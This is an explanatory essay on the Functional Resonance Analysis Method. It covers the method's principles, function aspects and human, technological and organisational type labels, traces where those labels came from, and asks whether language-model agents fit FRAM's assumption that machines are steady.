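# Human, technological and organisational functions in FRAM, and whether language-model agents fit them

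## How FRAM describes work

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method, or FRAM, is a way of modelling how people, machines and organisations get a piece of work done. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, published its basic principles in 2004 and the full theory in a 2012 book. He built it for accident investigation, but analysts also use it to judge the risks of future work and to design systems, most often in aviation and healthcare. A FRAM model lists the activities that the work needs, called functions, and records how each one depends on the others. The model is drawn as a web of hexagons, one per function.

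Analysts can also class each function as human, technological or organisational, which indicates how much its results are likely to differ from one occasion to the next. According to ICAO's *FRAM* (2024), a guide by the United Nations' civil aviation agency, technological functions are relatively stable, while human and organisational functions vary a good deal.

Sorting functions into human, technological and organisational was easy enough when the machines were pumps and flight computers. It is harder with a language-model agent, software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, calls tools, reads the results and continues toward a goal. The agent is a machine, but people give it jobs, such as fixing a program, that a person or a team used to do. The label matters because analysts spend most of their attention on the functions they expect to vary. They can initially take the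 agent's work as given if they call it technological, but its work becomes one of the first places to look for problems if they call it human or organisational. It may be that none of the labels fits, and judging that takes some knowledge of how the method works.

### The four principles

FRAM starts from four assumptions about work, which Hollnagel (2018) sets out in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, a handbook for people learning the method.

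The equivalence of successes and failures means that things go right and go wrong in much the same way. A FRAM analyst who wants to understand an accident therefore first studies how the same work goes on the many days without one. A conventional investigation looks for a broken part or mistaken act to fix or remove, which makes sense only if failures have special causes, and Hollnagel denies that they do.

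Hollnagel attributes this to approximate adjustment. Nobody can specify in advance everything a job will require, so people adjust their work to the time, tools and information they have. These usually run short, so the adjustments are approximate, nearly always good enough but occasionally not. Hollnagel says that individuals, groups and organisations make these adjustments, but he doesn't list machines. Part of his argument for why nobody can specify work in full is that neither humans nor organisations are "machines".

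FRAM uses emergence to explain surprising outcomes. The variability of a single function, meaning how much its output differs from one occasion to another, is rarely large enough to cause an accident and usually too small even to count as a failure. But the variability of several functions can combine to produce a disproportionately large effect. An investigator looking for a single failure may find none, because every function was behaving much as usual.

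That combination is called functional resonance. In physics, small pushes at the right frequency can set a structure swinging violently. ICAO gives the example of soldiers marching in step across a suspension bridge. In FRAM the small pushes are everyday adjustments, each too slight to notice, that happen to coincide. They can also cancel each other out, which steadies the work. The physics is only an analogy, and analysts do not calculate frequencies. Hollnagel describes the method as more qualitative than quantitative, mostly because there is no accepted way to put numbers on variability.

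He argues for the principles in general terms and offers no measurements to support them. They are premises, and a reader can find FRAM useful for diagramming work without accepting them all.

### Functions and their six aspects

A function is whatever has to happen to produce a certain result. Its name is a verb phrase, such as "to start a pump" or "to diagnose a patient", that describes what needs doing but not how or by what means. Hill and Slater (2024), in *Using a Metadata Approach to Extend the Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, even call functions "agent agnostic". This fits a little awkwardly with the type label, which depends on who or what does the work. If a barcode scanner checks a patient's identity instead of a nurse, the function stays the same but its type changes.

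The analyst describes each function by up to six aspects. Hollnagel teaches them with a deliberately trivial job, making a pot of instant noodles from the instructions on the lid: open the lid halfway, pour in boiling water, close the lid and weigh it down, wait two to three minutes, stir, and eat. The table takes most of its examples from the waiting step, and uses the pouring step for aspects that waiting doesn't illustrate.

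| Aspect | What it describes | In the noodle example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what the function transforms | Noodles covered with boiling water (the waiting can begin) |
| Output | The result | Tender noodles |
| Precondition | A state that must hold before the function begins, but that does not itself start it | A half-open lid, before anyone pours the water |
| Resource | Something the function needs or uses up while it runs | A clock or timer, which Hollnagel considers and leaves out for simplicity |
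| Control | Whatever supervises or regulates the function | The guidance on how far to fill the pot |
| Time | Any timing that affects the function | Two to three minutes |

Some of these categories are wider than their names suggest. Resources include things that work uses up, such as blood plasma in surgery, and things that remain afterwards, such as a mechanic's competence. Control covers plans, procedures and computer programs, as well as social expectations, including a worker's own idea of what colleagues expect. Analysts need not fill in all six aspects for every function, but Hollnagel points out that a model with only Inputs and Outputs is just a flow chart.

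The main rule in building a model is that aspects, as FRAM Functional Resonance's *How to Build a FRAM Model* puts it, "do not appear out of nowhere and do not disappear into nowhere". If a function has a Time aspect of two to three minutes, some other function must produce that information. The first draft of the noodle model has no such function, so the modeller has to add *to read the instructions*, a step few people would think to list. Similarly, if pouring needs boiling water, there must be a function for boiling it. By its third version, the noodle model has grown from six functions to nine.

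### Couplings, models and instantiations

Two functions are coupled when the Output of one has the same name as an aspect of the other. Opening the lid produces a half-open lid, which pouring the water requires, so pouring depends on opening. The FRAM software, not the modeller, draws this connection, based on the descriptions of the functions. One Output can feed many functions. In the noodle model, for example, reading the instructions has two Outputs, which between them act as Control for three other functions.

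A FRAM model shows only potential couplings, the ways functions could depend on each other in general. To analyse a real event or an imagined scenario, the analyst makes an instantiation, which is the model filled in with the conditions of one case. Only some of the potential couplings become actual in it, and Hollnagel treats those as fixed for as long as the conditions last. For an accident, the instantiation typically covers the whole event. ICAO uses a separate instantiation for each state the system passes through, and loosely compares them to the frames of a film.

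The order of functions in time also belongs to the instantiation. Functions that happened before the one under study are upstream of it, and later functions, which it may affect, are downstream. The same function can be upstream in one case and downstream in another, which is why Hollnagel insists that a FRAM model is not a flow diagram, although it looks like one.

Each function in a FRAM model seems to require another, so modellers need a place to stop. FRAM provides one by dividing functions into foreground and background. Foreground functions are those whose variability may matter to the outcome. Background functions supply something and are assumed to stay constant during the work, so the analyst can leave out what they require. Written instructions, for example, stay the same during a job, even if people follow them differently each time. The instructions may be wrong, since the analyst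 assumes only that they do not change. If the analyst doubts that assumption, writing and maintaining the instructions becomes a foreground function and the model grows.

The distinction between background and foreground functions is easy to confuse with the type label, because both can lead an analyst to treat a function as steady. A background function is constant because the analyst has decided that it lies at the edge of the study. Hollnagel says that the distinction has nothing to do with the type of function. A person's work can be in the background, and a machine's work can be in the foreground, where the technological label still carries an expectation of steadiness. An agent's label therefore matters only when its work is in the foreground, since the analyst has already set aside the variability of any background function.

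### The four steps and the output scale

A FRAM analysis has four steps:

1. Identify the functions and describe their aspects.
2. Characterise the variability of each function, both what could vary in general (potential variability) and what the analyst should expect to vary under the conditions of a particular instantiation (actual variability).
3. Look for places where the variability of several functions could combine, by following the couplings.
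4. Recommend ways to monitor and manage the variability.

The last step doesn't always mean reducing it. Some variability leads to good results, and then the advice may be to encourage it.

In the second step, the analyst looks at a function's Output. If a person does a job differently every day but the result is always the same, the differences are in principle unimportant. The simple way to describe an Output is by its timing (too early, on time, too late or not at all) and its precision (precise, acceptable or imprecise). A more detailed version adds things such as duration, distance, direction and wrong targets, but Hollnagel recommends starting with the simple one.

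In FRAM, an Output's precision depends on who has to use it. A precise Output meets the needs of the downstream function and may even reduce its variability. An acceptable one is usable, but the receiver has to adjust a little. An imprecise one is incomplete, wrong, ambiguous or misleading, so the receiver has to take time to interpret or check it. A two-line handover note could be precise for a colleague of ten years but imprecise for someone in their first week. Analysts therefore can't rate a function without knowing which functions use its Output.

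A late or imprecise Output becomes part of the conditions under which the next function has to work, and what that function does determines whether the variability grows or dies out. In ICAO's coffee-making example, somebody puts the filter in badly, which is an imprecise Output. When the next person pours the water, the filter and powder may collapse. Usually they don't, because people glance at the filter and straighten it, which absorbs the variability before they pour the water.

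Doing this for a large model is slow. Hollnagel suggests beginning with functions that have many couplings. In one hospital model, for example, "check identity of patient" has five upstream couplings and three downstream. A closer look is most likely to be useful at such functions, but having many couplings does not mean that anything will go wrong there.

### Where the type label enters

Analysts use the type at the second step, to help guess how a function will vary. Many meet it in the FRAM Model Visualiser, free software that Rees Hill developed. *Instructions for use of the FRAM Model Visualiser (FMV)* (Hollnagel and Hill, 2020) describes version 2.1.4, in which the user sets each function's type from a menu with four choices: undefined, Technological, Human and Organisational. The user can record variability on the time and precision scales only after picking one of the last three,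 which opens a pane with the two scales and a short summary of what makes functions of that type vary. If the user marks the Output as anything other than on time and precise, a small wave appears on the hexagon. Setting the type back to undefined cancels the selection and removes the wave.

The software does not fill in the expected variability for each type. According to the instructions, the summary in the pane is "purely a memory aid", and a user can mark a technological function as late and imprecise just as easily as a human one. The type determines only whether the user can rate the function and which reminders they see while doing so. If a user can't decide what type an agent is and leaves it undefined, the function has no recorded variability, and on the screen it looks the same as one that somebody has examined and found steady.

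A paid extension also colours each foreground function by its variability in time and precision, and passes the greatest variability from upstream functions to downstream ones. Hill and Slater later judged the result simplistic because it had no structured account of how potential couplings become actual ones.

Newer versions have moved away from built-in categories, though it is less clear whether they still have the type menu. Hill and Slater write that "early versions" let users set a type and a rating. When users began to invent their own categories, the developers chose not to extend the built-in ones and worked instead on a metadata layer, where users can attach any named values to a function and calculate with them. Version 2.1.4 already had the type menu in the free program and metadata in the paid extension, and the instructions do not make metadata depend on a type. An analyst could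 therefore use metadata to describe an agent's variability without calling the agent human, technological or organisational. Few may do so, since Slater and Hill, in *An "intelligent" FMV (Fram Model Visualiser)*, say that most users are unaware of the quantitative features or see no need for them.

Anyone who wants a fourth entry in the menu will probably have to arrange it themselves. The code is open source. According to FRAM Functional Resonance's *The Future Availability of the FRAM Model Visualiser (FMV) Software* (2025), the community version stays free on GitHub, but requests for changes have gone through consultancy since June 2025. FRAM Functional Resonance's *Overview of Tools* describes a growing range of other programs for building and analysing FRAM models.

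Taken literally, the handbook's definitions make the functions that agents perform technological, because machines perform them and machines in most cases include information technology. Hollnagel's examples of technical systems that can do things by themselves are a washing machine and an "intelligent" assistant. In 2018 the latter probably meant something closer to a voice assistant that sets timers than to software that spends an afternoon rewriting a program. He also says that the three categories exist "mainly for practical reasons" and reflect no deep theoretical insight. If the categories serve only to help analysts anticipate variability, what an agent is made of matters less than how its output varies.

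## What FRAM assumes about human, technological and organisational functions

If the type labels exist to help analysts anticipate variability, their meaning lies mostly in the variability an analyst should expect from each type. Hollnagel describes this variability by its frequency, which is how quickly performance changes, and its amplitude, which is how much it changes. High frequency means roughly that the work can change from one hour to the next.

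### The three defaults

Hollnagel expects human functions to vary with high frequency and large amplitude, organisational functions to vary with low frequency but large amplitude, and technological functions to show no significant variability. For each type, he also lists sources of variability that arise inside the function (endogenous) and from the conditions around it (exogenous). Hollnagel and Hill, in their instructions for the FRAM software, attribute the same lists to both Hollnagel's 2012 book and his 2018 handbook.

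| | Technological | Human | Organisational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what does the work | Machines, in most cases including information technology | An individual or a small group | A group of people, sometimes very large, with explicitly organised activities |
| Frequency | None given | High | Low |
| Amplitude | Not significant | Large | Large |
| Endogenous sources | Inner workings too complicated for anyone to know fully; wear of physical parts | Fatigue, stress, time of day, illness; personality, cognitive style, biased judgement | Quality of communication, authority gradient (how hard it is to question a superior), confidence, culture, organisational memory |
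| Exogenous sources | Poor maintenance, unsuitable operating conditions, faulty sensors, overloading, misuse | Peer pressure, unspoken norms, standards and requirements, commercial and political considerations | Customers, regulators, commercial pressure, supply of resources and spare parts, weather |

Hollnagel attributes the high frequency of variability in human work to how quickly people react, especially to one another. A nurse might check charts carefully at ten o'clock and hurriedly at a quarter past because a colleague has gone home ill. The differences can be dramatic "for better or worse", so a large amplitude does not imply poor performance. The same nurse may also notice something that no procedure would have caught.

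Hollnagel treats an organisation's functions as belonging to the system itself rather than to the people who work in it. These functions change rarely, but the changes are large. For example, a hospital might discharge patients in the same way for three years and then change the procedure on every ward within a week. The distinction between organisational and human functions is loose, because he counts small groups as human even when they are formal. A formal team of five could count as either, depending on the level at which the analyst describes its work.

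Unlike the human and organisational defaults, the technological default doesn't describe a pattern of variation that analysts can look for in advance. An analyst who concludes that a machine does vary can consult the list of sources, but the list doesn't indicate whether to expect quick or slow changes, since wear suggests slow change and overloading suggests sudden change.

Hollnagel treats technological functions as steady by default because engineers design technology to be predictable and reliable. That is a good reason to expect a pump to be steady, but a weaker one when the designers wanted something else. A casino's card shuffler is designed to give unpredictable results, but it would still count as steady in FRAM because every deck comes out shuffled, which is all the dealer needs. Software that writes text can also vary by design, but its users may care a good deal which version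 they get. Hollnagel cites no measurements for this default or for those covering human and organisational functions, so all three are best read as experienced guesses.

The defaults also leave out the effect of earlier functions on later ones, which he considers the main reason for variability in real situations. A label printer that works perfectly still prints the wrong name if a clerk has typed the wrong name. A function's type therefore covers only the variability that comes from the function itself and its working conditions. If an agent gives two different answers because two people worded the same request differently, at least part of the variation came from upstream, and it doesn't show that the technological default was wrong.

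### When potential variability becomes actual

A FRAM analyst first asks what could vary in general (potential variability) and then what to expect in the case at hand (actual variability). According to Hollnagel, a machine's variability stays potential as long as the machine runs under nominal conditions, which are roughly those its designers had in mind. He says the potential variability of people and organisations becomes actual unless working conditions are "absolutely ideal".

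Suppose a hospital pharmacy has a machine that counts tablets, a pharmacist who checks prescriptions and a purchasing department that orders stock. All three have potential variability. The machine may miscount if dust covers its sensor, the pharmacist may check more or less thoroughly, and the department may switch to a supplier whose packets look different. The analyst then considers an afternoon when the machine has just been serviced and the pharmacist is slightly behind. By Hollnagel's rule, the analyst treats the machine's count as steady because its conditions are nominal, and expects the pharmacist's checks to vary because the pharmacist is working in less than ideal conditions.

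The conditions for purchasing are not ideal either, so the analyst should expect variability. But an organisation's variability has low frequency and may not show within one afternoon, though it would show in a comparison of this Tuesday with one six months earlier. The analyst can therefore use the rule to predict what they will see only if they also know how long the period under study is.

Nominal conditions are common, since people mostly use machines for their intended purpose. Absolutely ideal conditions hardly ever occur because, according to Hollnagel, time, tools and information usually run short. On an ordinary day, then, the analyst will treat nearly every machine as steady and expect nearly every person to vary. The analyst will consider whether a machine varies only when there is a specific reason to, such as the dusty sensor.

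Actual variability is always a subset of potential variability. Hollnagel therefore advises analysts to describe potential variability first, so that a particular scenario doesn't narrow their view. An analyst who records no potential variability for the tablet counter because it is a machine will have none to refer to when analysing a scenario in which the sensor gets dusty.

The rule also seems to conflict with the list of endogenous sources. Hollnagel says that software can vary because nobody really knows how it functions, and this remains true under nominal conditions. A program may contain a fault that appears only with an unusual but permitted combination of inputs, and physical parts wear out in normal use. He doesn't reconcile the two passages. The most natural way to do so is to read the rule as saying that such problems seldom matter much under nominal conditions. That is reasonable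 for a pump with a familiar rate of wear, but for complicated software an analyst would need some idea of how often unexpected behaviour occurs.

Someone must also have specified the nominal conditions. A pump has ratings for pressure and temperature, but general-purpose software rarely has such exact specifications for the requests people may type into it. Without them, an analyst can't easily tell whether a given request falls within the conditions under which Hollnagel expects steady performance.

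### Steady output and fixed behaviour

Hollnagel doesn't name his default assumption about technology, but it can be called the "machine-invariance assumption". It combines the claim that a machine's output is steady with the claim that the machine doesn't adjust how it works to suit the conditions. Either claim can be false while the other is true, but they are easy to treat as one. For example, *The Turing Analogy in FRAM*, a note from Functional Resonance that likens FRAM functions to idealised computers, contrasts "human adaptability and machine precision", although adaptability and precision are not opposites.

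| | Steady output | Varying output |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't adjust | A new clock | A clock with a worn gear |
| Adjusts | A thermostat | A pharmacist on a busy afternoon |

A thermostat keeps a room at about the same temperature by turning the heating on and off all day in response to the weather and to people opening windows. In FRAM, the Output of *to keep the room warm* is steady, and the differences in how the boiler runs are in principle unimportant. The clock with the worn gear, by contrast, loses a few minutes on some days and more on others, without correcting for the wear or responding to anything around it.

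The thermostat may seem a poor example of adjustment, because it follows a rule that its designer fixed in advance, whereas Hollnagel's approximate adjustments call for judgement about what will be good enough. It shows that machines can respond to conditions, but it does not refute the stronger claim that machines never work out a response that nobody specified. That claim is the more interesting one for language-model agents. An agent that finds a file missing, searches for a substitute and continues with it has done more than a thermostat can, whether or not the substitute was a good choice.

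Hollnagel states the first claim explicitly, as a default. He mostly implies the second by leaving machines out when he explains who adjusts. The second claim also matters less at the second step of an analysis, where the analyst rates only the timing and precision of the Output, so a machine that adjusts well enough to keep its Output steady needs no special treatment there.

The second claim matters when the analyst looks for functional resonance, because Hollnagel defines it in two ways. The broader definition covers any everyday variability, so the worn clock can contribute, for example by making a late delivery seem on time. The more formal one covers only variability that can happen when "multiple approximate adjustments coincide", and the clock makes no adjustments. An analyst who took the formal definition literally would leave out every machine that varies without adjusting, and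 might also overlook one that does adjust, because they assumed that machines don't. The broader definition is more useful for work that mixes people and machines.

The two claims also call for different evidence. If an agent does the same task ten times under the same conditions and produces ten noticeably different results, that counts against steady output but doesn't show that the agent adjusted to anything. If the agent meets a different obstacle each time and still delivers the same result, its output is steady and it does adjust. An experiment that measures only the results can't distinguish this agent from one that never met an obstacle.

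Hollnagel suggests interviewing workers to find out how they adjust their work. His sample questions include how they adjust an activity to different conditions, how time pressure affects them, and what they do when information is missing. An analyst who believes that machines don't adjust has no reason to ask these questions about a machine. If that belief is wrong, the analyst still needs the answers, and would probably have to get them from records of what the machine did or by testing it under different conditions.

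### How much Hollnagel commits himself to

Hollnagel states the assumption that technology is stable more weakly than many short summaries do. He tells analysts to treat technology as stable "unless there is reason to believe otherwise" and says that it can be variable. After reviewing the sources of variability, he concludes that no type of function is free of it, and he offers the defaults "for simplicity". His clearest example of technology that people don't fully understand is software, so he was also thinking of technology more complex than pumps and washing machines.

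One variable machine therefore does not refute the default. FRAM analysts have reported several, and Hollnagel can accept them all as cases in which there was reason to believe otherwise. A better objection would be that, for some class of machines, there is nearly always such a reason. The default would then be the wrong starting point for that class, even though it allows each exception.

In practice, though, the default has more influence than its cautious wording suggests. Hollnagel concludes from it that the variability of human and organisational functions, whether potential or actual, "is of most interest". An analyst should treat a machine as steady only until there is a reason not to, but one who has already decided that the machine is of little interest is less likely to find that reason.

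Functional Resonance's *A FRAM GLOSSARY* has a more ambitious version of the idea, which it calls bimodal functioning. A technological component either works or doesn't, and can be replaced when it stops working, whereas people don't have two modes like this. The glossary says the principle becomes blurred in systems that have very many parts or depend on software, because these may freeze, work intermittently or drift slowly. It says the principle still holds for them, since their individual components are bimodal and the only problem is that the systems are too complicated to describe adequately.

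This defence doesn't help much within FRAM, which describes functions without focusing on components. If a program freezes twice a week, the function that needs its result gets it late twice a week, even though every transistor was either working or not. The point about complexity can also count against the defence. Hollnagel explains human adjustment by saying that work is underspecified, and he also calls the inner workings of some technology underspecified. Yet he concludes that people must adjust and only that machines may vary. He never explains why underspecified technology should not also adjust, and in 2018 he may have seen little need to, since few machines adjusted in the way people do.

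ICAO's 2024 guide for aviation has a shorter version, in which technological functions "are relatively stable" with no exceptions given. Hollnagel also uses the words "relatively stable" at one point, but the guide omits his phrase about reasons to believe otherwise, his remark about software and his rule about nominal conditions. A safety officer who learned FRAM from the guide alone would know that technology is steady compared with people, but not when to stop relying on that assumption.

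ICAO is looser than Hollnagel in other respects. It introduces the three types with the word "Originally", which suggests that users may have moved beyond them, and it mentions that analysts can now use metadata to describe more precisely how functions behave. It says that adjustments are inevitable in daily work but doesn't specify who makes them. It also divides variability into only two kinds and counts the effect of other functions as external, whereas Hollnagel treats that effect as a separate source. A machine that received a bad Input would therefore have external variability under ICAO's division, while under Hollnagel's the machine and its conditions could be entirely steady.

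The underlying idea isn't unique to FRAM. ICAO's *Summary SRM Methodology and Tools*, a companion document on methods for managing safety risk, describes humans as "less easy to predict than machinery" in a passage on the bowtie method, which maps the causes and consequences of a hazard. FRAM differs by making the idea a default that analysts apply function by function, so a wrong guess can affect a particular part of the model.

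### Where the labels came from

Hollnagel says that FRAM's three categories follow a long tradition in safety studies, and he matches them to the letters M, T and O, for "huMan", technology and organisation. The letters usually stand for Man-Technology-Organisation, a term that Andersson and Rollenhagen, in *The MTO Concept and Organisational Learning at Forsmark NPP, Sweden*, trace to the Swedish nuclear industry. Swedes adopted it as a counterpart to the American idea of human factors after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station, in 1979. Utilities and regulators used it for knowledge and techniques concerned with how people and organisations affect nuclear safety. Its proponents hoped that naming all three elements would encourage people to consider the whole system.

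The term is still in use. According to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Man-Technology-Organisation*, the regulator supervises how the three interact at nuclear facilities, from control room layout to safety culture, and employs experts in human behaviour as well as technical experts. Hollnagel first developed FRAM while in Linköping, Sweden, according to *Framing the FRAM*, a review of research on the method that he co-authored with Patriarca, Di Gravio and others.

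In the nuclear tradition, the three letters are mainly a reminder of what to look at, so that an inspector who examines the reactor doesn't forget the staff. They don't imply that the staff vary more than the reactor, or that they vary in a particular pattern. FRAM took over the categories and added predictions about variability. Those predictions need separate support, which decades of using the categories in Swedish nuclear safety don't provide.

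Early FRAM also had another way of judging variability, a checklist of common performance conditions. The 2004 version, which Hollnagel called the Functional Resonance *Accident* Model, had eleven of them. A slightly longer list of twelve appears in Functional Resonance's *FRAM 2008 minutes* (2008), the record of a meeting of FRAM users, with the instruction to consider both normal and worst-case variability:

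- Training and experience, available time, circadian rhythm, and the number of goals and how to resolve conflicts between them, which mostly concern individual people.
- Availability of resources, access to procedures and methods, conditions of work, and the quality of the human-machine interface and operational support, which mostly concern equipment and surroundings.
- Quality of communication, crew collaboration, support from the organisation, and the organisation's learning, which mostly concern groups and organisations.

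The minutes give the twelve as a single list, and the grouping here is only to make them easier to read. The list covers all three elements of the Swedish term, but technology appears mainly as something that makes a person's job easier or harder. An unreliable computer would matter because somebody has to work with it. Patriarca and colleagues likewise say the eleven conditions can affect human performance, in their discussion of an early FRAM study of accidents in which autopilots had surprised the crew.

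Bellini, Ceravolo and Nesi (2017) have a similar emphasis in their FRAM model of how a city's transport copes with flash floods. They begin with six sources of human and organisational variability from Hollnagel's earlier writing: human physiology and psychology, higher-level psychological traits such as adaptability, organisational demands, social pressures, the immediate context, and the wider environment. Technical problems come under the wider environment, along with the weather, so machines are part of what people have to cope with and their own variability isn't a subject in itself.

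Bellini and colleagues also explain that analysts rated each condition as stable or variable but adequate, stable or variable but inadequate, or unpredictable. These ratings depend on the circumstances in which the work takes place, whereas a type label gives the analyst an expectation before anyone has described those circumstances.

The checklist is missing from Hollnagel's 2018 handbook, although parts of it survive in his lists of sources. For example, circadian rhythm became "diurnal rhythm" under human functions, and communication and resources moved to the organisational column. Other researchers kept using the conditions to quantify variability. Patriarca and colleagues report that Macchi used them to score variability in a safety assessment of a German system that warns air traffic controllers when aircraft fly too low. Hirose and colleagues weighted them with fuzzy logic, which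 allows partial degrees of truth, to study how a crew's departures from procedure grew before a fatal 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia.

The older checklist has an advantage for language-model agents because it starts from the situation, which an analyst can investigate. The analyst can ask whether an agent has adequate procedures, enough time and compatible goals without first deciding whether it is human, technological or organisational. Some conditions would not carry over, such as circadian rhythm, which agents do not have, and a list built around people may miss what is specific to software.

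This history helps explain Hollnagel's remark that the three categories serve "mainly for practical reasons". He doesn't state the reasons, but the obvious one is that large models are slow to analyse, so it helps to have a rough idea of where to begin. He warns in the same handbook that large sets of categories can be cumbersome and artificially limit an analysis.

If the categories are only practical, an analyst can override a default without contradicting any of FRAM's four principles. Classifying an agent as technology then doesn't prove that it is steady, because the label is only a guess about how such things usually behave. Patriarca and colleagues treated the categories freely when they built a FRAM model of FRAM. They used colours to separate the functions that analysts perform from the organisational functions of the company under study, and added another colour for an "abstract"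 function, the development of FRAM theory, but had none for technology.

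## Why people were seen as adjusting and machines as steady

The expectation that people adjust and machines stay steady is older than FRAM. It comes from a question engineers faced after the Second World War, when they could build machines to do much of the work in a control room and had to decide what to leave to people. This decision is called function allocation, and the answers influenced what Hollnagel later assumed about each type of function.

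### Dividing work between people and machines

In 1951 Paul Fitts, an American psychologist, published a report on air navigation and traffic control. According to Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, he proposed asking of each essential function whether a human operator or a machine should perform it. To help decide, the report listed what each does better. Fitts considered people better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases and using judgement. He considered machines better at reacting quickly, applying great force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, calculating, and doing many things at once.

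Fitts compared people with "present-day machines", so he was not claiming that the list would hold forever, and parts of it no longer do. A phone can now store more facts than its owner and recognise a song in a noisy café. Improvising was probably the human strength that machines seemed least likely to match.

In 1963 another psychologist, Nehemiah Jordan, reduced lists like this one to the claim that people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible. His description of machines matches both halves of the machine-invariance assumption. Jordan was summarising what others believed and didn't measure either half.

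Jordan also thought that comparing people with machines was a mistake. He argued that once someone can describe a task precisely enough to compare the two on it, an engineer can usually build a machine that does it better. People are left with the tasks that nobody could describe so precisely, so Jordan called people and machines complementary. As Hollnagel and Dekker recount, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves that operator the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, often with little support.

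Hollnagel and Dekker think the comparison between people and machines favoured machines from the start. Fitts wrote of "the relative fallibility of a man to a machine", and if the machine is the standard, a person's flexibility looks like unreliability. Employers could then train people to be more uniform, design equipment around their limits, or replace them with automation. In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener complained about "gadget worshippers" who were impatient with people's unpredictability (quoted in slides by Hollnagel, 2018).

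Hollnagel and Dekker consider variability an asset. One of their examples is a 1996 study by Richard Cook and David Woods of anaesthetic teams who had to use new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. The teams needed a particular display to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and brought that window up on the screen. The teams came to call this the "normal" screen, although they had to set it up every time because the equipment did not adjust itself to the operation.

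Fitts and Hollnagel both thought that people vary and machines mostly don't, but they disagreed about whether human variability is good or bad. Fitts saw the machine's consistency as a strength, while Hollnagel saw its inflexibility as a limitation that people have to make up for. FRAM rejected the older opinion of people but kept the older description of machines, which may be why that description received less scrutiny.

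### A definition that leaves room for machines

Hollnagel came to this view through cognitive systems engineering, an approach to designing work that he developed with David Woods. Baxter, in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, traces the approach to three problems of the 1970s: computers were making work more complex, organisations were introducing new technology badly, and the available models treated people as fairly simple processors of information. Much of the early work concerned nuclear power. Hollnagel and Woods explain in *Cognitive systems engineering* (1999), a reprint of their founding 1983 paper, that older studies of people and machines had dealt mainly with the physical and physiological side.

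In that paper they defined a cognitive system by what it does. Hollnagel and Dekker reproduce the definition, which has several parts:

- It is goal oriented, and its behaviour relies on manipulating symbols.
- It uses knowledge of the world, including rules of thumb, as a guide.
- It is adaptive and "able to view a problem in more than one way".
- It uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan its actions and to change them.

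None of this restricts the term to people. Most machines in 1983 would have failed the test, but only because their abilities were limited. A flight computer pursued a goal and manipulated symbols, but it couldn't decide that it had misunderstood the problem and start again.

Hollnagel and Woods revised the definition of a cognitive system in their 2005 book *Joint Cognitive Systems*. In the new version, quoted in Bade's review of the book, *Cognitive systems* (2008), a cognitive system can "modify its behaviour on the basis of experience" to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends". Anti-entropic roughly means keeping order where things would otherwise drift into disorder, as power station operators do when they keep the station's temperature within limits. The definition no longer mentions symbols, self-knowledge or the ability to see a problem in several ways. Baxter reads it as covering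 anything that can control what it does, which includes most living organisms, organisations and some kinds of machine.

A language-model agent that tries one repair to a program, sees it fail and tries another meets much of the 1983 definition, though people may disagree about whether it has knowledge of itself. The 2005 definition is shorter but not obviously easier to apply, because it depends on what counts as experience. During a job, the agent reads the result of each action and changes what it does next. The underlying model normally stays the same between jobs, so the agent carries nothing it learned into the next job unless somebody saves notes for it. A pharmacist learns both during a job and from one job to the next. If learning within one job is enough, the agent qualifies. If the change has to last, an agent without saved notes doesn't qualify, but one with them might.

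Hollnagel and Woods were more interested in studying people and machines together than in classifying machines. Their basic unit is the joint cognitive system, which can be a person with a tool, a group of people or, according to Bade, a set of machines working with other machines. Its parts act together, so an analyst asks whether the whole system keeps control of the situation, and is less concerned with which part adapted. FRAM also focuses on what gets done, but it separates the parts again by labelling functions as human, technological or organisational. The joint cognitive system, an idea from the same school, could therefore be a reason not to rely heavily on that label.

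### The machine as an automaton

To describe a machine precisely, Hollnagel and Dekker use the automaton, a mathematical model of a device that moves between a limited number of states. It has a set of inputs *I*, a set of outputs *O*, a set of internal states *S*, and two rules. The rule λ: *S* × *I* → *S* gives the next state for each combination of current state and input, and δ: *S* × *I* → *O* gives the output.

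A room heater with a keypad makes a simple example. It has two modes, and a button switches between them.

| Current state | Input | Next state (λ) | Output (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature mode | 20 | Temperature mode | Keeps the room at 20 degrees |
| Timer mode | 20 | Timer mode | Switches off after 20 minutes |
| Temperature mode | Mode button | Timer mode | Shows a clock |
| Timer mode | Mode button | Temperature mode | Shows a thermometer |

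The heater always does the same thing for the same state and input, so it is consistent in Jordan's sense. It is also inflexible in his sense, because its table has no row for anything its designer left out. If someone types a letter, the heater may do nothing or return to some default state. Hollnagel and Dekker say that a machine may also misinterpret an input whose meaning the designer didn't define carefully enough, and end up in a state that nobody anticipated.

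The heater works only if its user supplies one of the inputs it accepts. The designer therefore ends up treating the user as an automaton too, who reads the display in the one correct way and presses one of a few correct buttons. Hollnagel and Woods called this the forced automaton analogy in their 2005 book. They were thinking of menus and icons, which make a program easier to use in the situations its designer anticipated and harder in any others.

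The mathematical definition of an automaton doesn't by itself show that machines are steady and don't adjust, though it may seem to. Any program on an ordinary computer fits the definition, because the computer has a finite memory. A language-model agent fits it too, provided that the "state" includes everything in memory and the "inputs" include any random numbers the program draws. Yet the agent can produce a different report every morning or work around a missing file. The heater was rigid because its designer had listed its states and inputs and chosen a response to each one. Nobody writes such a list for an agent. It accepts any text, so it rarely meets an input it can't process and is more likely to misunderstand one.

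Hollnagel and Dekker call the automaton useless for describing a machine that works with a person, because the analyst has to consider the two together. They also argue that the analyst will probably have to use the same analogy for both, even if that means describing machines in somewhat human terms. They give this as the reason for the idea of joint cognitive systems and quote the 1983 definition.

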